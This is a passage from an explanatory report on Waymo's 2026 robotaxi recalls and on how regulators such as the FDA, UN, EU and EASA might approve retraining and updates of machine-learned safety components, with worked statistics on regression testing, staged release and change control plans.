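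Waymo's reply is stronger than it may look. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is 1.7 a week, and at that rate the cars would have received dozens between March and November, even allowing for the summer holidays. Either the cars behave better or people have become less likely to cite them. But citations are a poor count of violations. The 22 September event led to none, and not every bus has stop-arm cameras like the one in the January event.

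### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads a car might slow for such water without stopping.

The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules so that cars would avoid places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, it decided to recall all 3,791 driverless cars. If safety is judged by outcomes, one event without an injury is very little evidence. It was enough for Waymo to act because the engineers could see what the software had done, and every other car would have done the same.

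The restrictions were an interim measure, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report. NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions covered only faster roads. They may have worked there, but they didn't keep the cars out of floodwater.

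### Closed freeway lanes

The six Phoenix entries in April 2026 were into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance, and a better feed of road closures could have identified those zones. Waymo therefore made operational changes first. The seven Bay Area entries followed within a month, and Waymo then changed the software as well. It also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone, according to NHTSA's recall report.

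People in and around the cars saw some of this. A passenger told CBS News that his Waymo sped through a Bay Area construction zone in May with police chasing it, and eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the November recall filing, says that between 1 October and 6 November, after Waymo's cars had returned to the freeways, eight of them failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where the cars could drive. Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones, and the company added restrictions on 10 and 11 November. The recall covers 4,488 cars.

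California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then imposed the freeway ban on 11 November. Its reasons included the entries near Burlingame and a car on another freeway that tried to pass police vehicles while they were slowing traffic. The DMV called the cars an imminent hazard and noted that the latest entries happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo answered that the entries had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states and said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The company told Engadget that the recalls were standard steps in validating and refining its technology as it expands to more complex driving (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

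The lack of collisions in 11 entries is weak evidence that the entries were safe. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision is still about 24% per entry. In the cones example, one missed closure in 20 ends in a collision, and at that rate there would be a 57% chance of 11 entries without one. The bound would be even higher if the three cars on 9 November entered the same empty lane, because they would then amount to little more than one test.

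The fleet's crash rate would not have revealed the problem either. Suppose the cars have 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, as in the calculation above, and drive two million miles a week. They would have about ten injury crashes every two months. If closed lanes added one more every two months, the rate would rise by a tenth, and it would take about ten years to distinguish that increase from chance.

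Neither the June software nor the restriction of 6 November stopped the entries. They may have made entries rarer, but judging that would require knowing how many closures the cars passed before and after each change.

Waymo issued a second recall in November after a crash exposed a narrow fault. In May, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer who was directing traffic. When passing vehicles hid the officer from view, the car no longer followed the instruction, drove into the junction and hit another vehicle. Waymo identified this as the only collision caused by the fault, and finished updating the software on 6 November.

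### What data would settle

Both sides can accept that Waymo's cars may injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers and still be unfit to drive near freeway roadworks. They are more likely to disagree about what a regulator should do in that case.

People who judge by outcomes could object to the freeway ban because many of the barred passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Suppose that human drivers would cause ten injury crashes over some distance, and that Waymo's cars would cause two in ordinary driving and one in closed lanes over the same distance. The ban would then replace three injury crashes with ten.

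This is a serious argument, but it needs freeway figures. The claim of 80% fewer injury crashes dates from December 2025, when the freeway service was new, so it probably reflects mostly city streets. The calculation also lumps passengers and road workers together, although passengers get the benefit and road workers bear much of the risk in a closed lane. A regulator can lift a ban when the company shows that it has fixed the fault. The ban was reasonable because a software correction and repeated restrictions had failed to stop the entries, and no public figures showed that the freeway service was safer overall.

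Most of the remaining disagreement is about missing denominators. For each situation of concern, a company could publish how many times its cars encountered it, how many times they failed, which software they were using and how often human drivers fail in the same place. Stop-arm cameras already record both human drivers and driverless cars. If one human driver in 100 passed a stopped bus illegally, about 300 encounters without a violation would show at the 95% confidence level that Waymo's cars do so less often. Waymo must have some of these data, because its Safety Board reviewed the rates at which human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the first recall.

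For closed lanes, the company could compare equal numbers of closures before and after a change. If entries fell from 11 to three, a drop that large would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if entries were independent. A fall from 11 to six would prove very little. For school buses, NHTSA could use its current query to request monthly counts of incidents and encounters, then publish them. The counts would show whether incidents became rarer after the correction or simply had more time to occur.

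## Who should approve changes to a learned component?

US law did not require Waymo to get approval for its school-bus and construction-zone corrections, because US vehicle makers certify their own vehicles. If approval had been required, Waymo would have had to run cars with a known fault for longer or take them off the road while it waited. But an earlier update had introduced the school-bus fault, and an outside reviewer might have stopped that update.

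Some engineers and regulators want an independent authority to reassess every significant change. Others would approve a bounded set of changes in advance and let the maker carry them out without further approval. The most permissive would let the component keep learning in service, as long as monitors keep it within limits. They disagree largely about how far evidence on the old version applies to the new one.

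### Why retraining can break what used to work

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers it uses to turn a picture into an output. The same weights handle daylight cones and night-time cones, so a change that helps with one can harm the other. A toy detector with only two weights shows how:

score = a × orange + b × reflection

The detector reports a cone if the score is above 1. Its makers start with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, then retrain it on night-time pictures. Night traffic is full of red and orange tail lights, so training lowers a to 0.9 and raises b to 1.3.

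| Object | Orange | Reflection | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone at night | 0 | 1 | 0.8 (missed) | 1.3 |
| Tail light at night | 1 | 0 | 1.2 (false alarm) | 0.9 |
| Cone in daylight, good reflective band | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.55 |
| Cone in daylight, worn band | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 (missed) |

Retraining has fixed both night-time errors, but the detector now misses cones with worn bands because it can't distinguish them from tail lights. A real network has far more weights and could learn the difference, but only if the training pictures include enough worn cones to affect the average error over all the pictures, which is what training reduces.

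The example fleet meets 50,000 closures a year. For its detector, the same trade might look like this:

| Situation | Closures a year | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 5,000 | 45.5 | 22.5 |
| Daylight, good bands | 44,000 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Daylight, worn bands | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| All | 50,000 | 50 | 36.9 |

The new version misses a quarter fewer closures, which raises the share detected from 99.90% to 99.93%. But it misses one worn-band closure in 100, where the old version missed one in 10,000. The change is an improvement for the fleet as a whole but a serious step back for a road crew with old cones, and the daylight tests of the old version do not reveal this problem.

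### Regression tests, shadow operation and staged release

A regression test runs the new version on cases the old version got right and counts the new errors. It is easy to run and repeat, and it catches any loss in situations that the test set covers well. If the set has 3,000 closures in the same mix as the road, 60 of them have worn bands, and there is a 55% chance that the new version detects all 60. The engineers would need about 300 worn-band closures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, and they are unlikely to collect that many unless they already suspect a problem. The test also becomes less useful with repeated use, because a team that retrains twenty versions and keeps the one with the best test score is partly fitting the detector to the test.

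In shadow operation, the new version runs in the cars and receives the same images, but the old version still drives. Staff review the cases where the two disagree. The new version therefore meets the real mix of conditions, including ones nobody thought to put in a test set. In three months the fleet would meet 250 worn-band closures in daylight, with a 92% chance that the new version misses at least one that the old version detects. If both versions miss a closure, though, there is no disagreement to review. Shadow operation also can't show the effects of the new version's driving, such as how a lorry behind would react if the car braked harder for cones.

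Staged release does show that, because the new version drives a small part of the fleet before the rest gets it. It is good at finding frequent faults, such as braking for imaginary cones, but poor at finding rare ones. For example, a tenth of the fleet meets about eight worn-band closures in a month, with an 8% chance of a single miss. A release in June also doesn't test the new version in snow. Waymo's monitoring found the first known school-bus event a month after the release date, so a first stage of two weeks would have ended too early. Staging mainly helps by exposing fewer people to faults nobody has found yet, provided the company can quickly restore the old version.

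### Reassessing every significant change

Adelard's engineers point out that nobody can reliably predict what retraining will do to a large model. Good results for the old version are therefore weak evidence about the new one, which is the best argument for a fresh assessment. An independent reviewer also has no release date to meet. Car makers already do part of this. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a document that describes retraining as producing a new version of the system, which the maker must validate again, have assessed again and install under the UN's rules for software updates.

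Review also delays good updates. The retrained cone detector would miss about 13 fewer closures a year, so a six-month review would lead to about 6.5 extra misses. Suppose a bad update would raise misses from 50 to 200 a year and the company would take two months to notice. A review that stopped the update would prevent 25 misses. If reviewers catch every bad update, a six-month review reduces total misses only if more than about one update in five is bad, while a two-week review reduces them even if only one in 50 is bad. If reviewers catch only half of the bad updates, the threshold for the six-month review rises to about one in three.

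So the argument depends on how fast and how good the reviewers are. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the US, told NHTSA that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the new UN rules envisage. It added that heavy documentation can freeze specifications and slow updates. The Alliance would benefit from lighter review, but its point about capacity is hard to dismiss.

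A "significant" change is also difficult to define. Retraining may alter every weight in a network while leaving nearly all its outputs the same, so a definition based on the number of changed weights would make every retraining significant. Comparing outputs is more sensible, but it means running the tests before the authority has decided whether they are needed.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

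The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval for changes in advance. A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment, and the August 2025 edition keeps all three. The guidance isn't binding, and makers can propose another approach that meets the law.

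One example is software that monitors the heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level of adults in intensive care and raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The software gives eight false alarms per patient per day, and its maker wants to reduce that. (The FDA's own examples include patient monitoring, but the details and numbers here are illustrative.)

The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans. In this case, the maker will retrain the software on recordings from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The inputs, the type of patient and the purpose stay the same.

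The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and install each change. It has four parts:

- Data management: the maker collects recordings from at least ten hospitals, two doctors label each episode, and no patient appears in both the training and the test data.
- Retraining: the maker may change the weights, but not the inputs or the type of network.
- Performance evaluation: the new version must give fewer false alarms and detect at least 90% of unstable episodes, both in patients with pacemakers and in those without.
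- Update procedures: three hospitals get the new version first, the maker tells staff what has changed, and it can restore the old version.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. Nurses are less likely to ignore a monitor that raises fewer false alarms. But a version that raises fewer alarms could also miss a patient in trouble. To control that risk, the maker sets a separate 90% mark for patients with pacemakers, which produce unusual heart signals. The guidance also recommends linking every planned change to the parts of the protocol that cover it.

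A year later, the retrained version gives five false alarms per patient per day, with these results:

| Patients | Unstable episodes tested | Detected by old version | Detected by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a pacemaker | 1,800 | 92% | 94% |
| With a pacemaker | 200 | 91% | 84% |
| All | 2,000 | 91.9% | 93.0% |

This version would pass if the plan had only an overall mark, but it fails the separate mark, so the maker can't release it under the plan. The number of episodes matters as much as the mark. With 200 episodes, the 95% range around 84% is about 78% to 88%, which is entirely below 90%. If the test had included only 20 episodes from patients with pacemakers and the software had detected 17, the range would be about 62% to 97%, too wide to show whether the software met the 90% mark. A good plan therefore specifies how many cases each group needs.

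Suppose the maker also finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The plan doesn't cover this new purpose, so the maker has to go back to the FDA. The FDA's guidance covers when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The maker can't simply lower the 90% mark either, because the FDA treats an authorised plan as a technological characteristic of the device.

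The strongest argument for such plans is that the maker commits to pass marks before it knows the results, so it can't choose a convenient test afterwards. The regulator can also examine the method once, thoroughly, instead of hurrying through every version. But it no longer sees each result before release, and the tests can miss failures in situations the plan doesn't list. If nobody had thought of pacemakers, the version in the table would have passed.

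### How far makers use the plans

Carvalho et al. (2025) count 1,016 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had approved by the end of 2024. Of these, 15 (1.5%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), though the final guidance on these plans had come out only that December. Most makers were still not using them in May 2026, when Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reported on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues. Dabek and colleagues call this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They may be right, but a maker that doesn't intend to retrain its model doesn't need a plan.

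It is too early to tell whether devices with plans do better in service. Even if 5% of all AI devices were eventually recalled, there would be a 46% chance of no recalls among 15 devices with plans, so an absence of recalls would be weak evidence that the plans help. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports that clinical performance studies were available for only 505 of 903 devices when the FDA cleared them. Without such a study, it is hard to show that an update made a device better or worse for patients. The plans are a reasonable model for regulators considering something similar for cars, but there is no evidence yet that they reduce harm.

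### Learning in service

People who favour learning in service can fairly argue that a locked model may become less safe when conditions change. The cone detector's miss rate rose from 1 to 3.7 in 1,000 when more roadworks moved to the night, although nobody had changed the detector. A component that learns could adapt within days, and could suit a particular hospital or city better than any general release.

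A component that learns from its own outputs can reinforce its mistakes. A self-driving car that misses a lane closure may record the lane as empty, then learn from that record to classify similar lanes as empty. It needs correct labels from another source, such as a feed of planned closures, though that feed is least useful for closures a crew has just set up.

Evidence also accumulates too slowly to check a detector that changes often. The fleet meets about 137 closures a day, so even if staff check every one, each version needs 22 days to collect the 3,000 closures that could support a miss rate of one in 1,000. A detector that updates every night would be replaced 21 times before the first check was complete. If each of the fleet's 1,000 cars learned separately, each car's detector would need 60 years to meet 3,000 closures. This supports Adelard's doubts about components that keep learning.

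Run-time assurance makes the position more defensible. If a verified guard limits speed and force, a factory robot can keep learning smoother movements without anyone approving each one. The cone detector lacks such a guard, because nothing simpler can recognise a closed lane. In practice, most AI medical devices are still locked models, according to expert opinions that IntuitionLabs summarises. The automotive document from GlobalAutoRegs also rules out incremental training in the field.

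### UN Regulation No. 185

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two matching sets of requirements for cars that can do all the driving in at least some conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that their legal force differs. Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it. It comes under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU and Japan, approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says it thinks the United States almost certainly won't.

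Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving the agreement's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted a wait of about a month.

Both texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, as Japan's representative told the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk from development until long after sale. Auditors examine this system. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, as under UL 4600, showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as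 safely as a competent and careful human. The texts set no numerical threshold for either requirement. Each car must also record safety-relevant data.

After sale, the manufacturer has to monitor how the cars perform in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authority and use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis. The draft defined "significant" and "critical" occurrences, with thresholds that include injuries needing medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that these thresholds would count somebody who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, or a car that can't drive because of minor sensor damage. They would also miss a car that speeds through an empty closed lane, because it injures nobody and needs no tow.

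In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding leading indicators, more objective definitions of occurrences, and a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures to the monitoring requirements (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). It supported the indicators with data from SHRP2, a US study of everyday driving that recorded 1,402 crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the ROC curve of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good scores, but a short distance comes just before almost any crash into the vehicle in front. The scores don't show that a fleet with more short gaps this year will have more crashes next year, and they are based on human drivers.

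Two of the October proposals address who approves changes. The Commission wants explicit rules for how monitoring findings lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. The Netherlands proposes an "AI management system", in which authorities would oversee how a company handles data, testing and changes, and would not have to re-approve model updates (GlobalAutoRegs). This would give the maker more freedom than the FDA's plan, under which the agency sees the list of changes and the pass marks. An audit can establish that a company always runs regression tests, but not that the tests include worn cones. The Dutch proposal would be safer if it also required pass marks for each situation.

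### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which classes AI systems by risk, takes an approach close to the FDA's. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life and document how it does so. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into identifying risks, estimating them (including those from foreseeable misuse), reducing them and testing the system. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. The Article 9 process must cover any new risks that these data reveal.

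Article 43(4) requires a substantially modified system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that goes on learning after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes to a locked model. So the Act permits learning in service in principle, but only within changes the provider foresaw. A provider could promise that a detector's miss rate will stay below a limit, but would find it much harder to describe in advance what the detector will learn on the road.

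According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

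Cars and aircraft are largely outside this scheme because they have their own approval laws. When the Commission writes rules on AI under those laws, it has to take Article 9 into account, but not Articles 43 and 72.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the most cautious approach. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, and excludes learning in operation. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation (NPA 2025-07) on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

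In aviation, EASA's rules divide design changes into minor and major ones, and a design organisation with the right approval can sign off minor changes itself. Retraining fits this scheme badly because a change counts as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and nobody can predict whether retraining will have one. Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269 looks better, since upgrades to the learned component then need less re-approval.

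### Evidence for loosening control

An authority that now reassesses every change could test whether advance approval would be safe enough. For each update, it would record the result of the maker's own tests and then the result of its full review. The break-even figures for the cone detector can be used to estimate how many updates it would need to record. If a review takes six months, about 15 updates in a row with no bad ones would show at the 95% level that fewer than one in five is bad, which would mean the delay does more harm than good. If a review takes two weeks, the authority would need about 150 such updates in a row. This is a strong reason to try making reviews faster before abandoning them.

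Waiting for 150 updates could take many years, so the authority should also test the maker's protocol with deliberately planted faults. Outsiders would retrain copies of the detector so that each got worse in one situation, such as worn cones or spray, and mix them with sound versions. If the maker's tests caught all 60 of 60 damaged versions, their true miss rate would probably be below 5%. The outsiders should choose the situations, because the people who wrote the plan would tend to pick those it already covers.

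Before a company lets a component learn in service, it needs evidence that faults can be detected and reversed quickly enough. It could run a learning version in shadow beside the locked one for a year, plant faults in it, and measure how long the monitor takes to detect them and restore an earlier version. The test would have to use labels that don't come from the component. The harm a fault could do in that time, with the guard working, has to stay within the accepted risk.

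The cone detector would probably fail this test for now. Each check takes 22 days, so it could learn at most about once every three weeks, which is hardly different from releasing new versions under a plan. A warehouse robot that picks up 3,000 boxes a day and detects a dropped box within seconds would be a much better place to start, because it could collect the same amount of evidence in a day.
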